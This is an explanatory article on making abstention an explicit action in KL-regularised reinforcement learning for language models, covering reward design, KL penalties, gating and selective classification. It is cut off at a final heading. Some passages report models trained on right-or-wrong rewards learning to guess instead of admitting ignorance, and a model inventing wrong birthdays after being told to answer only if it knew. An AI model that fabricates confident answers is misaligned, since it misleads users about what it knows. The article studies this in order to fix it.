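# Abstention as an explicit action in regularised reinforcement learning for language models

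## What does it mean for a language model to abstain as an action?

In research on large language models, abstention means withholding an answer that is likely to be wrong. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until it chooses a special end token. It can write "I don't know", but only as a sequence of ordinary tokens, because it has no separate action for abstaining. Researchers can add an abstain action that ends generation at once and either passes the question to a fallback, such as a stronger model or a human expert, or returns no answer. This action earns a fixed reward, so reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, can teach the model when to stop and when to continue. The learning is "regularised" when a penalty keeps the trained model close to the model it started from.

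A language model is asked how many of the possible sequences of ten coin tosses contain at least two heads. The answer is 1,013, which is all 1,024 sequences minus the one with no heads and the ten with one head. About thirty tokens into its working, the model writes "exactly two heads" instead of "at least two", and at token 200 it is confirming a count of 45. It can stop now, or it can use a few hundred more tokens to finish and most likely answer 45. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice and cites earlier findings that incorrect solutions tend to be longer than correct ones. A failed attempt therefore tends to use more computation than a successful one and still gives the user a wrong answer.

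### Generation as a decision process

A Markov decision process is the usual tool for comparing the two courses. It describes a task by its states, the actions available in each state, how actions lead to new states, and the rewards. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the version for text. The state is the prompt together with every token written so far (the prefix), and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because choosing a token appends it to the prefix. The reward is zero at every step except the one that produces the end token, when a grader scores the complete answer. In the coin problem, the grader compares the final number with 1,013 and gives a reward of 1 or 0, so nothing at token 30 marks the misreading as a mistake.

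A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model is already a policy, because it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Training adjusts the model's own weights to make token sequences that earn more reward more likely, so it needs no separate decision-making network.

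Since the reward comes only at the end, any judgement at token 200 has to rest on a forecast. The value function, V, is the expected future reward from a given state if the policy carries on from there. Davidov and colleagues show that, with rewards of 0 and 1 and no penalty for straying, V equals the probability that the finished answer will be correct, given the prompt and the prefix.

Some invented numbers for the coin problem make this concrete. Suppose that at the fork the model writes "at least" with probability 0.8, and that 85% of the continuations from there end at 1,013. With probability 0.2 it writes "exactly", and only 10% of those continuations recover. Just before the fork,

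V = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70.

One token later, V is either 0.85 or 0.10. If the first thirty tokens only restate the question, the empty answer also has a value of 0.70, which is the model's success probability q on this prompt. If the misreading is still in place at token 200, V might be 0.05. Abstaining would then be better if the abstention reward r_⊥ were 0.3 on the same scale, though how to set r_⊥ is a separate question.

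V depends on whether the final answer will be correct, not on whether the working is correct so far. A model can correct an earlier mistake, or reach the right number and then abandon it. Davidov and colleagues make this point against methods that check intermediate answers, arguing that only the final answer's correctness matters for the decision to stop. V also depends on the policy, so a stronger model continuing from the same 200 tokens might be much more likely to reach a correct answer. The true V is unknown during generation, so in practice it has to be estimated.

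### The reference policy and the KL penalty

Most reinforcement learning for language models maximises something other than plain average reward. It subtracts a charge for distance from a reference policy, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, usually after supervised training on example answers. For a prompt x and an answer y the objective is

J_β(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

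The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from the trained policy π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. If training doubles the probability of an answer, the logarithm is about 0.69, so with β = 0.1 the penalty for that answer is about 0.07, compared with a reward of 1 for being correct.

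*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the common reason for such a penalty. In training from human feedback, the grader is a reward model, a neural network fitted to human preferences, and a policy that maximises only the grader's score may exploit its errors. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy from drifting to where the reward model is unreliable. This reason is much weaker in mathematics, where a program can compare the answer with a known solution. Some researchers then drop the penalty, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), where a rule-based verifier does the grading.

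Another reason for the penalty would hold even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that a policy maximising reward alone puts all its probability on the top-scoring outputs. If a single text scores highest, the best policy produces only that text, an outcome they call distribution collapse. The collapse is somewhat milder under right-or-wrong grading, because a great many texts tie at 1, but the objective still doesn't reward keeping any variety among them. Losing that variety matters for abstention because, as Korbak and colleagues note, a model that keeps its full distribution also keeps a usable measure of its own uncertainty. Staying near the reference almost always means giving up some reward, and β determines how much.

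Davidov and colleagues keep the penalty in their general definitions but set β to zero for several of their results. They argue that training needs β above zero to prevent collapse, but that people who use the finished model care about correct answers, not about how close the model is to a reference.

### How training changes the policy

A policy gradient method samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. A negative advantage lowers the probability. The widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes its baseline from a learned value function, typically a second network about as large as the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), needs no such network. It samples a group of answers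 to the same prompt (64 in that work), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so in a wrong answer, a misreading at token 30 and the correct arithmetic after it are penalised equally. Because an answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group, the makeup of a group can distort what a model learns about abstaining. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this dependence is also why practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods.

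### What sets the abstain action apart

The word "abstention" covers much more than this one action. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as refusing to answer, and includes behaviour ranging from a flat "I don't know" to expressions of doubt and refusals on grounds of harm. The survey groups the reasons for abstaining under the question (it may be ambiguous, or nobody may know the answer), the model's knowledge, and human values. The coin problem is clear, answerable and harmless, so the only doubt is whether this model will get it right. The abstain action in the mathematical work addresses that doubt.

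Refusing a harmful request is a different decision, because it isn't made to avoid a wrong answer. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well be able to get every step right, and greater competence would strengthen the case for refusing.

A hedged reply still contains an answer. If a model writes "Probably 45, though I may have misread the question" and then the end token, the grader marks the 45. The warning may help a reader, but it doesn't affect a right-or-wrong reward. Wen and colleagues use the term partial abstention for replies that decline and then offer a guess. A written "I don't know" is the borderline case. If the grader recognises the phrase and gives it a fixed reward, the phrase works as an abstain action at the level of the whole answer, even though it consists of ordinary tokens. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way when training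 models on factual questions.

An abstain action is part of the policy, so training can change when the model takes it. A filter, by contrast, checks finished text from outside the policy. In the simplest version, which Korbak and colleagues describe, a program discards an unacceptable output and samples a new one. The model must generate the whole rejected answer first, and because the filter doesn't change the weights, the model keeps producing bad answers at the same rate.

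### Before, during and after generation

Wen and colleagues divide the methods that act when a model is in use into input-processing, in-processing and output-processing. Examples are, respectively, a test for ambiguous questions, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), and a second model that reviews the finished reply. In-processing also includes many kinds of uncertainty estimate and comparisons between several sampled responses, which need not involve stopping the model partway through a reply. Davidov and colleagues keep the three categories but define them by timing. For them, input processing predicts from the prompt whether the particular model will succeed, whereas for Wen and colleagues it assesses whether the question is answerable or safe.

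In the coin problem, a decision to abstain made before generation can draw only on the prompt. At that point V is 0.70, so with a fallback worth 0.3 the model should answer every time, including on the runs that will go wrong at token 30. When such a rule does abstain, it saves all the computation the answer would have taken. The prompt does carry some information about success. Afzal and colleagues, in work that Davidov and colleagues review, predicted with 60–76% accuracy whether step-by-step reasoning would succeed before the model had written any tokens. But the prompt can't be used to predict which path a randomly sampled answer will take.

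After generation the complete text is available, and a good checker will catch the 45. It will save no computation on that answer.

A model that decides whether to abstain during generation can use the prefix, which in this example contains nearly all the information. It could check at a single position chosen beforehand, but token 20 would be too early for the coin problem, and by token 400 most of the waste has already happened. The model could instead be allowed to abstain at every token, but if it stops as soon as it has written "exactly", it also gives up the one run in ten that would have recovered.

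### Why right-or-wrong rewards never favour abstaining

Adding the abstain action achieves nothing if the reward for taking it is zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for any grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including abstentions. Abstaining always scores 0, so any reply with some chance of being correct scores more on average. A blind guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, which gives it an expected score of about 0.003. The same reasoning applies halfway through an answer. V cannot fall below zero under this grading, so even at token 200, with V at 0.05, the model can expect a higher reward from continuing to 45 than from abstaining. The score does not account for the tokens the model would avoid generating by stopping.

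Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam that gives no marks for blank answers, where a student does best to guess. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

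GRPO trains the same incentive into the model's weights. Wei and colleagues tested a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, both advantages are zero, and the model doesn't learn to prefer either. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstention's reward is below the mean, so training makes abstaining less likely. No group can make abstaining more likely, because it always gets the lowest reward.

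The measured effect matches this. Before training with the binary reward, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without access to retrieved documents, correctly answered 40.1% of the questions in CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. It answered 44.5% wrongly and abstained on the remaining 15% or so. After training, it answered 42.8% correctly and 57.2% wrongly, and never abstained. Training increased the share of correct answers by less than three percentage points and the share of wrong answers by almost thirteen.

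## How is an abstain option added to the decision process?

A training system has to recognise an abstention to reward it differently from a wrong answer. Researchers can add a new token that means "abstain", treat a phrase such as "I don't know" as the abstain action, or have the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token. The method affects when the model can abstain and what the KL penalty measures.

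### A new token that ends the answer

Davidov and colleagues add one symbol, ⊥, to the model's vocabulary. A model with 32,000 tokens then has 32,001 possible actions at each position. The enlarged policy, written π†, divides its probability among all of them, so the model can abstain before writing anything or after any token.

Like the end token, ⊥ stops generation, but the grader doesn't score the text before it. Choosing ⊥ earns r_⊥, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, whatever the model has written so far. The other rewards don't change: the end token earns the grader's score, and every other token earns zero. In the coin problem with r_⊥ = 0.3, abstaining at token 200 earns 0.3, whereas finishing with 45 earns 0.

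### Why the usual KL penalty fails

These rewards leave out the KL penalty, which doesn't work in its usual form once a policy can abstain. The KL divergence compares π† with the reference policy using the ratio of their probabilities for each action. The reference policy has no ⊥ in its vocabulary, so it gives ⊥ a probability of zero. If π† gives ⊥ any positive probability, the ratio has a zero in its denominator and the divergence is infinite. For any β above zero, every policy that ever abstains would then score minus infinity.

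Assigning ⊥ a tiny reference probability would make the result depend heavily on an arbitrary number. With a reference probability of one in a million, a policy that always abstains at the first token has a divergence of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.38, which exceeds the maximum value of r_⊥. With a reference probability of one in a hundred, the penalty falls to 0.46.

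Davidov and colleagues leave ⊥ out of the comparison instead. At each position they take the probabilities that π† gives to ordinary tokens and rescale them to add up to 1:

s(π†)(y_t | x, y_{1:t−1}) = π†(y_t | x, y_{1:t−1}) / (1 − π†(⊥ | x, y_{1:t−1})).

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{1:t−1} is the text before it. The result, called the abstention-stripped policy, is the distribution of the next token given that the model doesn't abstain at that position. Suppose at the fork in the coin problem π† gives ⊥ a probability of 0.4, "at least" 0.48 and "exactly" 0.12. Dividing the last two by 0.6, the probability of not abstaining, gives 0.8 and 0.2. If the reference policy also has 0.8 and 0.2, this position adds nothing to the penalty, even though the new policy abstains there 40% of the time.

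The complete reward for the token at position t is then

- r_⊥, if the token is ⊥;
- r(x, y_{1:t}) − β log[ s(π†)(y_{1:t} | x) / π_ref(y_{1:t} | x) ], if it is the end token;
- 0, otherwise.

In the middle line, s(π†)(y_{1:t} | x) is the product of the rescaled probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. The rescaling would divide by zero at a position where the model is certain to abstain, but the formula uses the rescaled probabilities only for answers that reached the end token, and those answers cannot pass through such a position.

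If a policy never abstains, π†(⊥) is zero everywhere, every denominator is 1, and s(π†) is π†. The first line of the reward never applies, and the average of the remaining lines is the ordinary objective J_β. Every policy over the old vocabulary therefore keeps its old score.

### What an abandoned answer costs

For a policy that never abstains, the total penalty is the same whether it is applied token by token or all at once at the end, because the logarithms add. The timing matters once the model can abstain. Suppose a change in style during training has made the model twenty times as likely as the reference policy to write a particular stretch of working. If the rest of the answer adds nothing to the penalty, the model incurs 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.30, for finishing the answer, but no penalty for abandoning it after that stretch, because the penalty applies only at the end token.

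As a result, removing ⊥ avoids an infinite penalty but can also make the average penalty negative, which a true KL divergence can never be. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two openings with equal probability, while the trained policy chooses the first 90% of the time and always abstains after it. Only answers with the second opening reach the end. For that opening the logarithm is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.61, so the penalty adds 1.61β to their reward. The later discussion of the KL penalty covers the effect on the best policy.

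### The abstain token in practice

In the main method that Davidov and colleagues test, they leave the language model's weights unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier, to estimate V. The model therefore does not learn to output ⊥. Instead, the program runs the probe before each token and returns ⊥ if the estimate is below r_⊥. Otherwise, it samples the next token as usual. If the text reaches the maximum length, the program returns it as it stands.

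Formally, the model and the classifier together form a policy that gives ⊥ a probability of either 0 or 1 at each position. Wherever this policy continues, its stripped version is the original model. A developer needs no reinforcement learning to use the method, so the experiments don't show what happens when reinforcement learning trains ⊥ alongside the other tokens. One comparison method does fine-tune the model with explicit "abstain" and "do not abstain" tokens, but it checks them only at a preset position.

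### Phrases the model can already write

Using a phrase to abstain avoids the problem of a missing abstention token. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues classify each whole response as correct, uncertain or incorrect and, in the basic version, reward it with +1, 0 or −1 respectively. The decision process has one step, in which the model receives a prompt and chooses a response, which may be an abstention.

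The reference policy already gives abstentions some probability. Before Wei and colleagues trained it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without retrieved documents answered 30.6% of CRAG questions correctly and 48.1% incorrectly, and abstained on the remaining 21% or so. With retrieved documents, it abstained on about 13%. The ratio in the KL penalty is therefore finite, and Wei and colleagues use the standard GRPO objective with its KL term.

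That term applies to abstentions as it does to any other response, so doubling the probability of "I don't know" adds a penalty of only 0.07 at β = 0.1. If the phrase starts at 0.1% of attempts at a prompt and rises to 50%, the logarithm is 6.2 and the penalty for each abstention is 0.62. The penalty for starting to abstain is therefore much larger for a model that seldom admitted ignorance before training.

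A rare phrase is also hard to reinforce, because the model learns only from responses it samples. If the phrase appears in 0.1% of responses, a group of 64 has only about a 6% chance of containing it. Supervised training can make the phrase more common. For one baseline, Wei and colleagues sample 256 responses to each training question and make "I don't know" the target answer if none is correct.

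Training also requires a way to decide which responses count as abstentions. String matching, which looks for listed phrases, is predictable and takes little compute, but a list containing only "I don't know" misses "I can't recall who directed it" and wrongly catches "I don't know the exact day, but it was in July 1969." A judge, usually another language model, can handle more wordings, but its mistakes become part of the reward.

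### Why free-form refusals are hard to locate

Although the response can be treated as one choice, the model still writes it token by token. "I don't know" and "I believe it was 1969" both begin with "I", so the first token doesn't determine whether the model will abstain. The model may also work through a problem for several hundred tokens before abstaining, which prevents a wrong answer but saves little computation. Another of Wei and colleagues' baselines trains the model on such reasoning, using its own attempts that end in "I don't know" for questions it could not answer.

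Without a single decision position, the model's probability of abstaining is the total probability of all responses that the detector would count as refusals, which in practice has to be estimated by sampling. If 64 samples contain no refusal, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence. Training is also less precise because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Rewarding "I don't know" therefore also makes the opening "I" more likely, including in responses that go on to guess.

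### A gate at the first token

In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make the first token of each response a choice between answering and refusing. They use two tokens already in the model's vocabulary, one for each option, and block all others at that position. If the model chooses the refusal token, the response ends immediately; otherwise, it goes on to write an answer. They use this method to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on short factual questions.

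Suppose the model normally gives the answer symbol a probability of 0.06 at the first position, the refusal symbol 0.04, and all other tokens 0.90. Blocking the other tokens rescales the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Their log-odds, log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, describes the gate for this prompt in a single number. One pass through the model gives the exact probability of abstaining, here 0.4, without sampling or a judge.

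The reference policy has to go through the same gate. Suppose it normally gives the two symbols probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, which become 0.8 and 0.2 after the other tokens are blocked. If only the trained policy were gated, even an unchanged model would have a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, at this position, because the gate makes each symbol ten times more likely. Che and colleagues avoid this by blocking the same tokens in both policies. They also leave the end token after a refusal out of the KL calculation because the gate forces that token.

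Offering a model the option to abstain can change its behaviour before any training. Che and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model answered 91% of the questions it was able to answer without this option, but only 51% with it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model almost always answered, with a median answer probability of 1.000 on questions it handled well. The reference probability of abstaining thus depends on the model and the instructions as well as the question.

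The answers still need to be graded when a gate is used. Che and colleagues used a string matcher and checked 3,600 of its decisions by hand. On the harder questions, between 4.6% and 13.1% of answers were correct but graded as wrong, depending on the run and the stage of training, often because they used an alias or another language. The matcher rarely graded a wrong answer as correct. These errors concern only correctness, because the gate makes it clear whether the model abstained.

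### What each KL penalty covers

Che and colleagues split the KL divergence for the whole response into parts:

KL_seq = KL_gate + π_ans K_ans + π_abs K_abs.

KL_gate measures how much the two policies differ in how often they answer. K_ans measures how much their answers differ, and K_abs measures how much their refusals differ. π_ans and π_abs are the trained policy's probabilities of answering and refusing. The equation is exact for any policy whose responses divide into answers and refusals.

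In the example above, KL_gate = 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2), which is about 0.105. K_abs is zero because a refusal is a single symbol, with no wording to change. If K_ans is 0.4, the total penalty is 0.105 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.345. If Davidov and colleagues' policy could abstain only at the first position, its average penalty would be π_ans K_ans, or 0.24 here. In that special case, the two penalties differ by exactly KL_gate, the penalty for changing how often the model abstains.

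When the model abstains by writing a phrase, K_abs can be above zero. A model that switches from "I'm not sure" to "I don't know" incurs a penalty even if it abstains as often as before.

| Construction | Where the decision can fall | Reference probability of abstaining | What the KL penalty covers | How the system detects an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New token ⊥ | Any token position | Zero | Token choices in finished answers, after removing ⊥ | The ⊥ symbol |
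| First-token gate | The first position only | Above zero and read exactly | How often the model answers, and what its answers contain | The refusal symbol |
| Phrase | No fixed position; formally one choice per prompt | Above zero, but usually estimated by sampling | How often the model answers, and the wording of both answers and refusals | A string match or a judge |

The gate is precise, but it makes the model decide from the prompt alone. A free-form refusal can come after the model has worked on the problem. Che and colleagues did not test refusals without a designated decision position, so their results may not apply to a model that can say "I don't know" in its own words at any point.

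## What does the reward for abstaining mean?

The abstention reward, r_⊥, sets how likely a model's answer must be to be correct for answering to be worthwhile, however the model abstains. If a model decides from the prompt alone and has no KL penalty, it should choose the action with the higher average reward. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so answering earns q on average, where q is the probability that the answer is correct. Abstaining always earns r_⊥. The model should therefore answer when q is above r_⊥ and abstain when q is below it, and if they are equal, the choice makes no difference. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because a model that answers with probability a earns aq + (1 − a)r_⊥ on average, which lies between q and r_⊥. In the coin problem q is 0.70, so the model should answer if r_⊥ is 0.3 and abstain if it is 0.8.

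This is Chow's rule, under which a classifier rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, 2000). Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and he gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the best rejection rule and relates the error rate to the rejection rate.

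### Two scales for one rule

Many training rewards use a different scale, with +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The expected score for answering is then

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ,

which is above zero exactly when q > λ/(1 + λ). Adding λ to all three rewards and dividing by 1 + λ turns them into 1, 0 and λ/(1 + λ). Neither step changes which policy has the highest average reward, so the two scales express the same rule, with r_⊥ = λ/(1 + λ) and λ = r_⊥/(1 − r_⊥).

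With λ = 1, as in the basic TruthRL reward, the threshold is 0.50. With λ = 4.5, a value that Che and colleagues use, it is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. In the coin problem, answering scores 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 on average when λ = 1, so the model should answer. When λ = 4.5, answering scores 0.70 − 4.5 × 0.30 = −0.65 on average, so the model should abstain.

The conversion also affects the KL penalty. Rewards on the penalty scale are 1 + λ times as far apart, so the same β has less influence:

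E[r_penalty] − β·KL = (1 + λ) × (E[r_0/1] − (β/(1 + λ))·KL) − λ.

At λ = 4.5, a β of 0.05 on the penalty scale is equivalent to about 0.009 on the scale from 0 to 1. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β, with rewards on the penalty scale. Raising λ without changing β therefore changes both the threshold and the strength of the pull towards the reference policy. GRPO is an exception because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the factor of 1 + λ. Both scales then produce the same advantages, and a KL term added separately to the objective keeps its weight.

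### What the number should stand for

Suppose a developer can put a value on each outcome, in any unit: u_c for a correct answer, u_w for a wrong one and u_⊥ for an abstention. Rescaling gives

r_⊥ = (u_⊥ − u_w) / (u_c − u_w).

Suppose abstaining means silence, which neither saves nor wastes the user's time. If a correct answer saves 5 minutes and a wrong one wastes 45, r_⊥ is 45/50 = 0.9. Silence earns 90% of the reward for a correct answer, even though it doesn't help the user, because the scale sets a wrong answer at zero and a wrong answer wastes much more time than a correct one saves.

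When a fallback handles the prompts a model abstains on, Davidov and colleagues define r_⊥ as the fallback's utility, so it has to reflect how good the fallback is and what it costs. The fallback's accuracy should be measured on those prompts, because they tend to be hard for the first model and many may be hard for the fallback too. Suppose the fallback is a stronger model that is right on 90% of all prompts but only 60% of the ones it receives, and a call to it costs as much as 0.15 of a correct answer. Then r_⊥ should be 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45, rather than 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Changing r_⊥ also changes which prompts the fallback receives, so the developer has to measure its accuracy on them again.

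Even a well-measured r_⊥ is an average over prompts. The best rule would compare q with the fallback's value on the same prompt. A fixed reward matches that rule only if the fallback is about equally good on every prompt, which is nearly true of a reliable expert who charges a flat fee.

*Learning with Rejection* gives two examples of what abstaining costs: further medical tests, and transferring a caller from an automated system to a customer representative. These costs are fairly easy to estimate. Costs are harder to set for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, an example from Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, add that errors and rejections may be measured in different physical units. In such cases a developer can choose r_⊥ by its effect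 on the abstention rate, as Davidov and colleagues also describe, but r_⊥ then no longer measures what abstaining is worth.

### From one prompt to many

The effect of r_⊥ on a whole set of prompts follows from splitting the average reward into two parts. A share α of prompts ends in abstention and earns r_⊥ each. The remaining share, 1 − α, earns S on average. The objective is therefore

J = α·r_⊥ + (1 − α)·S.

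With β = 0 and right-or-wrong grading, S is the selective accuracy. If β is above zero, S also includes the KL penalty on the finished answers. Rearranging the equation gives J = r_⊥ + (1 − α)(S − r_⊥), so maximising J means maximising coverage, 1 − α, multiplied by the margin of S over r_⊥. Answering more prompts raises coverage but usually lowers the margin.

A hypothetical set of 100 prompts has four groups of 25, with success probabilities of 0.95, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.15. The model correctly identifies each prompt's group and follows Chow's rule.

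| Abstention reward | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 100% | 57.5% | 42.5 |
| 0.15 to 0.45 | 75% | 71.7% | 21.25 |
| 0.45 to 0.75 | 50% | 85% | 7.5 |
| 0.75 to 0.95 | 25% | 95% | 1.25 |

At r_⊥ = 0.5 the model answers two groups, and J is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.675. Answering three groups would give 0.6625, and answering one would give 0.6125. Selective accuracy S is 85%, although the threshold is 0.5, because S is an average over all the prompts the model answers and the threshold applies to the one with the lowest accuracy.

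Moving r_⊥ from 0 to 1 traces a curve of selective accuracy against coverage. Under Chow's rule, a higher r_⊥ gives higher selective accuracy, as the table shows. Davidov and colleagues write the opposite, but they also report much higher selective accuracy at high abstention rates in their own experiments.

### Risk and coverage

The same curve is central to selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to classify. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that assigns a label and one that gives the probability of accepting the input rather than abstaining. Coverage is the average acceptance probability. Risk is the average loss on accepted inputs, which equals one minus selective accuracy when answers are graded right or wrong.

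El-Yaniv and Wiener's risk–coverage curve runs from ordinary classification, with full coverage, to classification with no errors allowed. They show how to achieve zero error when some rule in a known set classifies every input correctly. The classifier keeps all the rules that fit the training examples and rejects any input for which those rules give different labels. If the set of rules is finite, the rejected share shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Coverage can fall to zero when the set is infinite, and they construct a case with linear classifiers in which any learner that guarantees zero errors has to reject every input.

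A language model that samples its answers doesn't meet the noise-free condition, since it can be right on one attempt at a prompt and wrong on the next. A low error rate is then the more useful goal. Geifman and El-Yaniv give a procedure for this that works with a trained classifier. The developer supplies a confidence score, a labelled sample, a target error rate and an acceptable chance of missing it. The procedure sorts the sample by confidence and uses binary search to find a low threshold that still meets the target. At each threshold, it counts the errors among accepted examples and uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper bound on the true error rate.

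They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of images. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and allowed a 0.1% chance of failure. For a target error rate of 1%, the resulting classifier answered 78.6% of a separate test set and was wrong on 0.92% of those answers.

Such a guarantee needs a lot of labelled data. With 5,000 examples the search tries 13 thresholds, and the 0.1% chance of failure has to cover all of them. If the classifier accepted 1,000 examples and got every one right, the procedure could still certify only that its error rate is below about 0.94%. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. It limits the average error rate over accepted inputs, so the error rate on one topic could be much higher. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive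 Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that such guarantees hold for a single target fixed in advance. A developer who tries several targets and keeps the most attractive result needs a stricter bound.

### A fixed reward or a fixed budget

A developer can set the reward for abstaining, the error rate, or the share of prompts on which the model may abstain. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, in which the model answers above a threshold, abstains below it, and may have to choose at random for prompts exactly on it.

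In the four-group example, suppose human experts can take 40 of the 100 prompts. The model should abstain on all 25 from the weakest group and a random 15 of the 25 with q = 0.45. It then answers 60 prompts and gets 47 right on average, for a selective accuracy of 78%. A developer who instead asks for a selective accuracy of 80% gets the same threshold of 0.45, but the model answers about 7 prompts from the q = 0.45 group instead of 10.

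The matching fixed reward in both cases is 0.45, because one more abstention would give up an answer with a 45% chance of being correct. With r_⊥ = 0.45, the model's expected reward is the same whether it answers all, some or none of the prompts with q = 0.45, so the reward alone doesn't determine that the model abstains 40 times. Real success probabilities usually vary smoothly, so hardly any prompts fall exactly on the threshold.

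A fixed reward and a fixed abstention budget behave differently when the prompts change. Suppose the easiest group disappears and the other three become equally common. With r_⊥ fixed at 0.5, the abstention rate rises from a half to two thirds, and selective accuracy falls from 85% to 75%. With a budget of one half, the model has to answer some prompts with q = 0.45, and selective accuracy falls to 65%. A fixed reward is therefore suitable when each referral incurs a fee, and a budget when referrals go to a team of experts with limited hours.

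A budget is harder to apply when the model can abstain at every token. For decisions about whole prompts, a developer can sort a batch by confidence and abstain on the lowest 40%. When the model can also abstain mid-answer, the abstention rate is the chance that it chooses ⊥ in at least one position, so the probability of abstaining that the budget allows at one position depends on the model's behaviour at all the others. A policy that abstains with a probability of 0.1% at each token abandons about 63% of answers within 1,000 tokens.

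Davidov and colleagues avoid this problem by maximising J, which replaces the shared budget with a comparison at each position between r_⊥ and the expected reward for continuing. The developer can still meet a budget by adjusting r_⊥ until the abstention rate on a test set meets it. However, the expected reward for continuing depends on whether the model will abstain later, so changing the rule at token 400 can change the right decision at token 200. Value-thresholding avoids this dependence by using the value of the policy that never abstains.

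### When a correct ranking is enough

To meet a budget, a model only needs to rank its prompts correctly. Suppose its confidences for the four groups are 0.99, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.70, which are far too high for the weaker groups. With a budget of 50 abstentions, the developer puts the threshold between 0.92 and 0.85, and the model still answers the right prompts. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls choosing the threshold this way coverage-calibration, although it doesn't require the scores to be accurate probabilities. Franc and colleagues prove that any score that orders inputs by their expected loss is enough.

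Treating r_⊥ as a stated utility places stricter requirements on the model's confidences. If the fallback is worth 0.8, the model should answer only the group with q = 0.95, which gives a J of 0.8375. If it relies on its reported confidences, it answers three groups and J falls to 0.7375, below the 0.8 it would get by abstaining on everything. The confidences therefore have to be calibrated, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. They need to be accurate mainly near the threshold, since an error between 0.95 and 0.99 wouldn't change any decision here. Calibration also lets the developer estimate the error rate without grading answers, using the relation in Chow's 1970 paper. For example, raising the threshold past 0.75 withdraws 25 answers, each with a 25% chance of error, so the expected number of wrong answers falls by 6.25.

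*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often makes calibration worse. Before comparing such a model's confidence with a stated r_⊥, a developer should check its confidence against graded answers. If the answers it is more confident in are still more likely to be correct, a correction fitted to those graded answers may be enough.

A good ranking isn't guaranteed either. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. One was the network's highest output, and the other was based on how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. At 60% coverage, the first score gave a 10% error rate and the second gave more than 20%.

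Fumera and colleagues show how a ranking can fail when the errors in the estimated probabilities differ between classes. If a model is overconfident about history and underconfident about arithmetic, any single threshold lets through too many history answers or blocks too many correct sums. They propose a separate threshold for each class, which gave higher accuracy than a single threshold on optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. Mid-answer decisions have a similar weakness, because a score of 0.4 has to mean the same at token 20 as at token 400.

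### Stating the threshold in the question

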